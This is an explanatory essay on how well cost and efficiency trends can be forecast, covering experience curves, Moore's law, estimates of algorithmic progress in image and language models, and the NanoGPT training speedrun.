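Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a range around cost forecasts by treating each technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a shock that raises cost permanently raises the expected path, and cost does not tend to return to the old trend line.

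Their forecast starts from the latest cost and repeats the average past change. It can go wrong in two ways:

- **Future shocks.** If each year's shock has variance K² and the shocks are independent, their total variance after τ years is τK².
- **A wrong estimate of the drift.** An average of m past yearly changes has variance K²/m. The forecast repeats the same mistake every year, so after τ years the mistake is τ times as large and its variance is τ²K²/m.

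Adding these gives:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The second term is larger than the first when τ exceeds m. So when a forecast covers a longer period than the record it is based on, uncertainty about the trend contributes more to the error than future shocks do. A ten-year forecast based on six yearly changes has about twice the error variance of one based on 33.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only six years of data. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implied, because shocks tended to carry over from one year to the next. They added a term for this and chose its strength to match the errors, which partly explains why the new formula fit well. Still, using the same strength for all technologies gave a good match at nearly every horizon. They found some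 evidence that progress beyond 11 years was slower than forecast, though they had less data at that range.

The next table applies their full formula to four technologies, using the parameters they estimated. Each forecast starts from the end of that technology's record.

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost | Forecast cost after ten years (start = 100%) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −39% | 0.7% | 0.07% to 6% |
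| DRAM | −36% | 1.1% | 0.03% to 40% |
| Solar panels | −10% | 37% | 9% to 153% |
| Aluminium | −2% | 82% | 39% to 173% |

For transistors, the central forecast is a fall in cost of about 150-fold, but the range runs from about 16-fold to 1,400-fold. A forecaster could be confident that transistors would become much cheaper, but not about how fast. For solar panels, it is uncertain whether the cost would fall at all over ten years. Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

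### Wartime production

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a model by the economist William Nordhaus to show how steep an experience curve can look when experience has no effect on cost. Suppose costs fall 5% a year for reasons unrelated to production, each 1% fall in price raises demand by 2%, and demand also grows 10% a year for other reasons. Production then grows by about 20% a year (2 × 5% + 10%). Plotting cost against cumulative production gives a neat curve with w = 0.25, or a 16% cost decline per doubling.

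American military production in the Second World War avoids much of this problem, because orders depended mainly on the war and rose sharply before falling again. Ford, for example, began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped dramatically by the following spring. The labour needed for each car fell more or less throughout, which suggests that cumulative production mattered more than current production.

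Experience with a product grows as time passes, so data on a single product can't separate their effects on cost. Lafond and colleagues used three large datasets to estimate how much of the fall in cost to attribute to experience and how much to a steady trend over time.

| Data | Attributed to experience | Attributed to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 67% | 33% |
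| Unit costs of 523 military products | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven procurement categories | 46% | 54% |

They concluded that experience and time contributed roughly equally. "Time" here means anything that lowered costs regardless of how many units of a product a factory had made, such as knowledge from other industries. If the same split applied to the earlier example of a 10% annual decline, cost would fall to about 47% of its starting level in the ten years after production stopped growing, about midway between the 34% implied by Moore's law and the 65% implied by Wright's.

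The contract-price result is the least secure. Lafond and colleagues left out one branch, which bought clothing and other common goods, because its prices had risen. When they gave each remaining category its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the original result. The result from the labour data held up better under the same check.

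They also had no monthly data on research and development for each product, so experience may partly be a proxy for research that grew along with production. Some researchers who studied individual factories gave experience less credit. One found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle bomber plant stopped improving when production slowed, and another attributed much of the improvement in building Liberty cargo ships to investment in equipment.

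The wartime evidence still supports a causal role for experience better than the ordinary correlation does. But as Lafond and colleagues point out, it applies most directly to the mass production of fixed designs. Wartime production therefore resembles learning to make a single generation of memory chips more than moving from one generation to the next, on which Moore's law also depended.

### Rhines's case for the experience curve

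Walden Rhines, then head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, argued in Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics* that Moore's law is a special case of the experience curve. He expected the cost of a switch to keep following the curve after Moore's law had become irrelevant, even if engineers replaced the silicon transistor with carbon nanotubes or something else.

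Rhines (2019), in *Chapter 3* of a series on the chip industry, writes that Moore's and Wright's laws coincide when most of the cost reduction comes from smaller features and larger wafers and the cumulative number of transistors grows exponentially. He attributes changes in the pace of Moore's law to a slowdown and later recovery in the growth of transistor shipments. Moore instead attributed the slowdown of the 1970s, which he had forecast, to engineers running out of wasted space on the chip.

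On SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, Rhines describes how Texas Instruments also used the curve to set prices. The company used the cost of the first 1,000 units of a new transistor to predict the cost after 100,000. It could then sell at a loss at first, win a large share of the market and profit later as costs fell. This strategy makes cause and effect harder to separate, because more production was expected to lower costs, and the low prices set in advance increased production.

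Rhines put the fall in revenue per transistor at about 32% a year in 2019, whereas Google has evidence that the cost of a transistor stopped falling around 2012. These figures measure different things. Rhines divided the whole industry's revenue by all the transistors it shipped, nearly all of which were in memory chips. According to Cadence, he found that memory costs were falling 39% a year and those of other chips 21%. Even 21% is a much faster fall than Google's data suggest, but Google compared successive manufacturing processes, while Rhines's figure covers every kind of chip outside memory.

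His record from 1954 to 2019 is good evidence that revenue per transistor fell as cumulative output rose, but much weaker evidence that the rise in output caused the fall. If buyers spent the same total on chips every year, revenue per transistor would fall in exact inverse proportion to annual output, whether experience had lowered costs or cheaper designs had raised demand. The wartime study makes it plausible that experience had some effect, but it also attributes about half the decline it examined to other causes.

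Rhines goes further and says the curve is "valid forever" in free markets, once adjusted for inflation. When prices rose above the curve in 2017 and 2018, he attributed this to a memory shortage and expected a later fall to make up for it. He also allows the unit to change from transistors to switches or to computing speed. These adjustments may be reasonable, but together they make the claim hard to test, because few observations could count against it.

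One part of his argument is a testable forecast. Prices should fall more slowly once production stops growing exponentially, so the curve could still hold while the yearly improvement that customers notice fades.

### Why chips are a poor sample

People cite chips as the example of exponential progress because the trend in chips lasted for decades. If it had ended in 1975, few writers would now use it to forecast other technologies. Choosing an example because its trend lasted makes long trends look more common than they are.

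A database of many technologies reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it. Nagy and colleagues needed ten years of unbroken data, which excluded any product that failed after three. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. This suited their purpose of studying improving technologies. However, they chose which to drop using each technology's full record, and a forecaster in the past would not have known which ones would go on improving.

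They also found that randomly removing about half of the remaining technologies made little difference to their results. This shows that no small group of technologies drove the findings, but it can't correct for technologies that were never in the sample. Most of the 53 were chemicals, and much of the chemical data came from a book published in 1972, just before the first oil crisis raised the cost of raw materials for many chemicals.

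The cost of transistors fell faster than that of any other technology in the sample except DNA sequencing and hard disks. Outside computer hardware and genomics, no technology's cost fell by more than about 11% a year.

Transistors also improved more steadily than expected for a technology improving that fast. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies generally had larger yearly shocks, and they fitted two curves to this relationship. For a technology improving as fast as transistors, the curves give a typical shock (K) of 0.31 or 0.40, compared with 0.24 for transistors. These larger values widen the 95% range for a ten-year forecast from a factor of about 10 either side of the central estimate to a factor of 18 or 43. A forecast for another fast-improving technology will therefore tend to have too narrow a range if it is modelled on transistors.

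## Gains in algorithmic efficiency, from image recognition to language models

Most data on experience curves concern physical goods, but AI also improves through better algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs follow. To compare this kind of progress with Moore's law, researchers hold a task fixed and measure how quickly the number of operations required to do it falls.

### Ordinary algorithms

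The broadest survey is Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021). According to MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve*, they used 57 textbooks and more than 1,110 research papers to trace the history of 113 algorithm families, each a set of algorithms that solve the same problem. Sherry and Thompson found that roughly half the families had improved little or not at all. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 to 43% of these families had improved faster than hardware on problems with a million items of input.

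A better algorithm often saves more on larger inputs, so the benefit of a single invention can grow as people work on larger problems. A simple way of sorting n items takes about n² steps, while quicksort takes about n × log₂(n) on average. Quicksort therefore needs about a hundredth as many steps for 1,000 items and about a fifty-thousandth as many for a million.

Progress on these problems has slowed. In the 1970s researchers discovered 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of the existing ones, and both figures fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had already reached their theoretical optimum, or that researchers had found the easy improvements first. An optimum is a firm limit, just as Moore's chips had only so much wasted space to remove.

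Studies of single problems usually give a more favourable picture. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. Grace advised treating the estimates as optimistic, since fast-improving problems attract attention and are easier to measure. On one benchmark of 1,892 scheduling and planning problems, commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years with hardware held fixed, but the benchmark's designer ran a company that sold such software. A later comparison of similar programs from about 2001 and 2020 found a 50-fold gain from software, or a doubling every three and a half years, compared with a 20-fold gain from hardware. The 50-fold figure leaves out many problems that only the newer programs could solve.

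### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, applied the same approach to AI in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their fixed task was to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the modern wave of interest in the field. AlexNet labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, and its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of them. Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks from scratch, stopped each one when it reached that accuracy, and counted the operations used.

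"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (2020) tracked the number of operations needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. Between 2012 and 2019 that number fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months, as five networks in turn set a new record low. Moore's law would have made the original training run about 11 times cheaper over the same period.

| Network | Year | Compute saved relative to AlexNet | Gain over the previous record |
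|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11x | 2.6x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 21x | 1.9x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25x | 1.2x |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44x | 1.8x |

Hernandez and Brown attribute the savings to several ideas, including sparser connections between a network's parts, a way of keeping its internal signals in a steady range, and automated searches for better designs. They did not test each idea separately, so they could not say how much each contributed.

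The measured gain depends on details of the method. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x. Changing how the step size varied during the newer networks' training often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

The measured gain also depends on the accuracy target. As Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out, an old network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer algorithms seem to add little. If the target is hard, the old network might never reach it, however much compute it is given, and algorithms then seem to explain almost all the progress. Hernandez and Brown found a similar halving time, 17 months, for a more demanding level of accuracy, which is somewhat reassuring. Their method also can't measure how much compute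 AlexNet itself saved over earlier systems, because none of them had reached its accuracy.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to image classifiers and estimated a shorter halving time of about nine months. Their 95% interval ran from three and a half months to more than two years, which includes the earlier figure.

Hernandez and Brown thought an algorithmic Moore's law might exist for AI and related problems. But all the tasks they measured had attracted heavy investment and were already known for rapid progress, so their sample has the same selection problem as using chips to represent technologies in general.

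### Estimates for language models

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and its error on new text is called its loss. Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper estimated algorithmic progress from 231 models that researchers had tested on a few standard collections of text since 2012. They started from a scaling law:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the model, and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as increasing N and D by a constant percentage each year, and they estimated the percentages that best fit the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so they could calculate from the two percentages how fast the compute needed for a given loss has fallen.

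"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a saving of 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x. Extended over 2014 to 2023, this rate implies that better algorithms improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. This figure is an extrapolation, since no comparison in the data shows a saving of even 10,000x. Newer models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from algorithms and how much from scale.

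Standard text collections are poor measures of skill in mathematics or programming, and tests of those skills soon become too easy to compare new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The method rates each model's capability and each test's difficulty on the same scale, so that a model scores about 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models can then be compared even if they have no tests in common.

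To turn capability into compute, they used this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The value of k, 0.168, is an average over three families of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because the models within each family differ in size but share a training method. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute, so the estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency is 6x a year.

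The weak point of the estimate is k. The first two LLaMA families imply savings of 5x and 4x a year, and the third implies 20x. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1x, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50x. A line through the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives 9x.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper estimates that the compute a later developer needs to match an earlier model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, based on a line drawn through the models that caught up with the least compute between 2023 and 2025.

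This figure includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason at length. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* called the figure an overestimate, because developers are more likely to have tuned recent models to the tests and the test questions are more likely to have leaked into those models' training data. The commenter also objected to counting training in reasoning, but the author replied that it is as much an algorithmic advance as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The reply is fair if the aim is to measure all progress in software, but a model that reasons at length uses more compute each time it runs, and a measure of training compute doesn't include that extra compute.

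| Estimate | Fixed target | Compute saved per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7x | |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5x | 1.4–10x |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts | 2.7x | 1.8–6x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined test scores | 6x | 1–50x |
| MIRI | Combined test scores, cheapest models | 16–60x | |

The figures rise down the table, but this is weak evidence that progress is speeding up. The later estimates cover more recent models, but they also count more kinds of improvement, and MIRI's tracks only the most efficient models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about 4x a year in 2025. That figure is within the ranges of three of the estimates. Nearly every central estimate is faster than the 1.41x a year of Moore's law, but how much faster is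 uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. It adds that most of the gain may come from better training data, in which case "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it.

### Where the gains came from

In 1975, Moore split the growth of component counts into its sources. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to do the same for the 22,000-fold gain in the algorithmic efficiency of language models. The researchers began with ablation experiments on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

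| Improvement | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Steadying the signals between layers | 1.87x |
| A better rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67x |
| A better way to encode word order | 1.44x |
| A better function inside each layer | 1.17x |
| A better schedule of step sizes | under 1.05x |

Together, these changes save less than their separate results suggest. Without the rule for adjusting parameters, the separate savings multiply to 3.55x, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed those changes together, the difference was only 1.33x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might work worse there than it did in the Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributes.

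They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, which reads text one word at a time. All the changes together saved 7.9x. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each word) brought the total to about 76x. That left about 290x unexplained.

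Scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggested an explanation. They trained LSTMs and transformers of up to 29 million parameters and measured how fast loss fell as training compute, C, grew. After they subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove, the rest was proportional to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for transformers. A transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72, to match an LSTM trained with C. The compute saving grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles for each tenfold increase in C.

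The next table is calculated from their fitted curves.

| Compute used by the LSTM | Saving from using a transformer |
|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 7x |
| 10^19 FLOP | 49x |
| 10^22 FLOP | 340x |

An improvement of this kind is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its benefit grows with training compute. Gundlach and colleagues identified one other, a better balance between model size and data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Their formula implied that a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 a Google DeepMind team training a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow about tenfold for the same increase in compute. The earlier advice had come from small models, where the mistake wasted little compute, but the waste grew with the size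 of training runs.

At the compute levels of 2023, the decomposition looks like this:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to transformers | 352x | 8.5 | 72% |
| Balancing model size and data | 3.7x | 1.9 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6x | 1.4 | 12% |
| All three | about 3,360x | 11.7 | 100% |

The total gain averages about 2.1x a year and is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000x. Better data, or many small changes that nobody tested, could explain the difference.

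Much of this rests on extrapolation. The compute budget for 2023 is more than 10,000 times larger than that of the biggest experiment, so a small error in the two exponents can change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, keeping the curve fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might bring them closer to transformers. However, another team had put the transformer's advantage at 20x to 50x at about 10^19 FLOP, and the fitted curves give 49x there. The exact total is therefore doubtful, but the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of it in all these variations.

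The comparison with Moore's law also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for models trained with 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress could have raised efficiency by as little as 20x, less than the 32x from doubling every two years. Only developers with very large compute budgets got gains in the thousands.

### Whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is "more punctuated than smooth", with long periods of refinement between rare design changes. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute most of the gain to many incremental changes. In a 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues also give the transformer a much smaller role. They estimate that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about a fifth of all progress on a logarithmic scale, but their statistical model doesn't let this advantage grow much with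 compute.

Even if the whole unexplained factor of 6.5 came from small improvements, the two large changes, the transformer and the better balance of model size and data, would still account for about 10.4 of the 14.4 doublings in a 22,000-fold gain, or 72%. This conclusion depends on the extrapolated exponents and covers only the initial training of language models up to 2023. In image recognition, five networks held the record in turn, with gains of 1.2x to 4.3x each, so no single change was as dominant.

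Rare innovations can produce a smooth trend. The transformer appeared in 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing each year because developers increased training compute by about 4x a year. Anyone who measured progress against an LSTM would have seen steady exponential improvement even if nobody had invented anything after 2017.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress can therefore depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. The models' algorithmic efficiency rises about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary transformers. Both figures are correct, but only the second is useful to a developer who already uses transformers and wants to predict gains from better algorithms.

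Scale-dependent innovations affect forecasts that split AI progress into hardware, spending and algorithms and treat the three as independent. If spending levelled off, training compute would grow more slowly, and so would the benefit of every such innovation. Algorithms might then improve more slowly too. Researchers might also miss the next scale-dependent innovation, because it could look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small experiment. By contrast, a smaller transistor was cheaper to make however many chips the customer bought.

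### Davidson's reply

Whether progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips matters in practice because some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster without much new hardware. The case for it relies partly on how fast algorithms have improved relative to the research effort spent on them. If growing compute raised that rate, the case is weaker.

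Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Mixture of experts might improve efficiency by only 1.1x in a training run of 10^20 FLOP but by 4x in one of 10^25 FLOP. If developers discover it while their runs are small and measure it after their runs have grown, they will record the 4x gain, even though they would have gained only 1.1x if compute had stayed fixed.

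Davidson accepts the objection but argues that it makes little difference, because AI companies probably compare each new model with a recent one. In his example, also invented, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of 3.3x. A fair test would run the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the resulting model, the true gain is 2.5x.

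The company has therefore overstated its yearly gain by a factor of 1.33. Measuring more often shrinks the error, because compute has less time to grow between comparisons. If algorithms and compute both advance evenly and the company measures every three months, the overstatement for the whole year falls to a factor of about 1.07, the fourth root of 1.33.

This is a good answer for a company that tracks its own progress closely. But Davidson is guessing at how companies measure it, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right. His answer also doesn't solve the problem for long historical series such as the 22,000-fold estimate, which spans nearly a decade of growing compute. And frequent measurement doesn't help researchers discover innovations that only work at scales they cannot afford.

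### Lu's argument for repeated doublings

Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that each further cut in a model's error takes so much more compute that developers can afford it only if efficiency keeps doubling. Efficiency here means the useful computation they get from a given amount of electricity and equipment, so better chips and software raise it, as well as better algorithms. Lu sees Moore's law as an expectation that an industry organised its work around, and thinks AI needs something similar, although AI has no agreed pace of improvement.

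Lu's formula gives the share of reducible error, the part that more training can remove, that is left after t years:

share left = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β × ln 2))^(−κ)

β is the number of efficiency doublings per year, and κ, set at 0.063, describes how slowly error falls as compute grows. The expression inside the outer brackets is the total computation accumulated so far, assuming that developers spend the same resources every year. With no doublings, that total is simply 1 + t.

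With an exponent of 0.063, halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.063), or about 60,000, times as much computation. If the original computation used one year of a flat budget, the larger one would take about 60,000 years without efficiency gains, about 29 years if efficiency doubled every two years, and about 20 years if it doubled every 16 months, the rate that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition.

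Actual budgets have grown. Genewein and colleagues report 2.5x yearly growth in hardware spending, which has the same effect in the formula as 1.3 extra doublings a year. The last two rows of the table add this growth to Lu's calculation.

| Yearly budget | Efficiency | Reducible error left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | No doublings | 86% |
| Flat | Doubles every two years | 75% |
| Flat | Doubles every 16 months | 69% |
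| Grows 2.5x a year | No doublings | 56% |
| Grows 2.5x a year | Doubles every two years | 46% |

A fast-growing budget with no efficiency gains reduces error more than a flat budget with efficiency doubling at either rate. Error can therefore keep falling without repeated doublings while spending grows this quickly, but not once that growth ends.

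## How know-how accumulates in model training

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency measure how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls, but they contain little information about how people reduce it. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides more detail because nearly every record comes with its code and a description of what changed.

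### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text held out from training. At that loss, it gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 4%.

The rules of *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) bar contestants from changing the text that the model learns from or using extra compiler settings, some of which save seconds of training but require very long preparation. Because results vary from run to run, contestants must also show with repeated runs that the average loss meets the target (p < 0.01). Entries that only make the same calculations run faster are exempt from this test.

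The starting point was a 45-minute run from May 2024, based on code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the time was 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. According to *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), there were 81 records by May and the time was about 81.8 seconds. Wang (2026) reported in June that a system built by the company Recursive had reached 77.34 seconds, against a previous best of 79.7.

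The table shows six of the changes. Some records combined several changes, so the gain does not always belong to one idea.

| Change | Kind | Date | Training time, minutes | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Optimiser | October 2024 | 31.4 → 24.9 | 21% |
| Separate tables for reading and predicting tokens | Architecture | November 2024 | 12.0 → 10.8 | 10% |
| 16-bit numbers for signals inside the model | Numerical precision | November 2024 | 8.2 → 7.8 | 5% |
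| FlexAttention | Architecture and kernels | November 2024 | 7.2 → 5.03 | 30% |
| Starting training sequences at the start of a document | Data handling | July 2025 | 2.896 → 2.863 | 1% |
| Computing half of a symmetric matrix | Kernel | July 2025 | 2.863 → 2.817 | 2% |

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its parameters. The parameters form matrices, and an adjustment to a matrix can be written as U × S × Vᵀ, where S holds the adjustment's size in each of several directions. A few directions usually dominate. The optimiser Muon replaces the adjustment with U × Vᵀ, which makes all the directions about equally large. Calculating this exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Jordan and colleagues found that the model then needed about a third less text, while each run's overhead rose by less than 2%.

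FlexAttention is a software library for attention, the operation in which a model weighs earlier tokens to predict the next one. It let contestants use sequences of about 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024, while skipping comparisons the model did not need. The last change in the table is a new kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose gives a symmetric result, so the kernel calculates half of it and copies the rest.

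### Whether the gains slow down

The next table is calculated from the record times. It uses a later re-timing of record 21, because changes to the rules and software had made the same code slightly slower.

| Period | Records | Time, minutes | Halving time | Average saving per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 – January 2025 | 1–20 | 45 → 2.99 | 2 months | 13% |
| January – October 2025 | 21–41 | 3.01 → 2.35 | 25 months | 1.2% |
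| October 2025 – March 2026 | 41–77 | 2.35 → 1.43 | 7 months | 1.4% |

Progress slowed sharply after the first eight months and later partly recovered. The saving per record fell to about a tenth of its early level and stayed there, so the recovery came from more frequent records rather than larger savings.

The early pace came partly from catching up. METR classified the records with help from an AI model and found that most of the first 20 applied or adapted existing techniques from elsewhere. Over the whole contest, imported ideas produced a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6-fold. Imported ideas made up more than half the progress on a logarithmic scale. Invention became more common once contestants had used up the published techniques, rising from one of the first 20 records to a third of the later ones.

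Most of the speedup came from fairly ordinary work. METR attributes about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain to changes it rates as shallow or moderate, such as adjusting settings or moving to a better library. This resembles how engineers learn in chip factories, although people could easily disagree about how deep an idea is.

The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, and one commenter on the LessWrong forum recalled thinking that the contest had saturated. It then fell by 20% in three months, so the plateau was evidently not a technical limit. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* was written by the contributor who made most of the changes behind that drop, a hobbyist who had studied language models for only six months. He tested many plausible ideas quickly instead of trying to predict which would work, and he looked for new ones in the model's behaviour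 rather than in papers that other contestants had already read.

Records include only successful attempts, so the total number of attempts is hard to recover. Recent accounts suggest that it is large. djdumpling and two Yale classmates tried a couple of dozen ideas before saving 0.6 seconds, less than 1% of the record time. Their successful change removes the part of attention's output that repeats information the model already has about the current token. Removing all of it narrowly missed the target, so they let the model learn how much to remove in each part of the network. This lowered the loss enough for them to cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410. On a newer track, which fixes almost everything except the optimiser, Prime Intellect used about 10,000 automated runs to cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

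Small gains also take more runs to detect. djdumpling found that the final loss varied by about 0.0014 between identical runs. The uncertainty in an average of n runs is 0.0014/√n, so confirming an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs. Even if good ideas were as common as before, each gain would take more runs to confirm as the gains got smaller. But the early records have no comparable count of attempts, so the fall in gain per attempt can't be measured.

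### Which methods work on larger models

Of these changes, Muon has the strongest evidence of working outside the contest. METR reports that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models, adopted it. For most of the other changes, the only evidence comes from much smaller models.

In January 2025 Jordan applied the accumulated methods to a 350-million-parameter model with its own target loss. This cut the training time 12-fold in a single step, from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes. Training of the small model had sped up 15-fold by then, so most of the benefit carried over to a model almost three times the size. Earlier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the methods of October 2024 matched GPT-2's score on a reasoning benchmark for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That was 2.5 times cheaper, at a time when the small model already trained about 3.5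 times faster.

Karpathy has since used many of the methods in nanochat, his own training project. He says that matching the full-size GPT-2 now costs about $73, down from about $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cheaper hardware accounts for part of this 600-fold fall, roughly a factor of ten according to Hans Gundlach in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*.

Jordan expects some of the tricks to fail at scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. Gundlach found similar gains on the small and medium models, and found no change in the speedrun whose benefit clearly grows with training compute. The speedrun may therefore show how people refine a method, but leave out the rare innovations that matter most in very large runs.

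### Process knowledge in large training runs

A speedrun contestant can repeat a failed run within minutes, but a large model can take months to train. Its developers therefore need to find mistakes before the run starts or fix them while it continues.

For a long time, much of the knowledge this requires was not written down. In their *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (2023), Godbole, Dahl and colleagues at Google and Harvard complained that people rarely documented the recipes they used to get good results. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) published an unusually frank record of training OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta. Over two months, hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. When the loss suddenly rose, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continued training with smaller steps.

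Small runs can replace some of this trial and error. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted a scaling law to the small models' losses and extended it to the planned run. Developers can also use the predicted curve to spot problems, because a loss that rises above it suggests a fault.

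Settings are harder to transfer from small models to large ones than predictions are, because the best step size for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, derived rules for scaling a network's starting values and step sizes with its width, so that the best settings stay roughly the same. They tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion parameters. The large model beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as training it.

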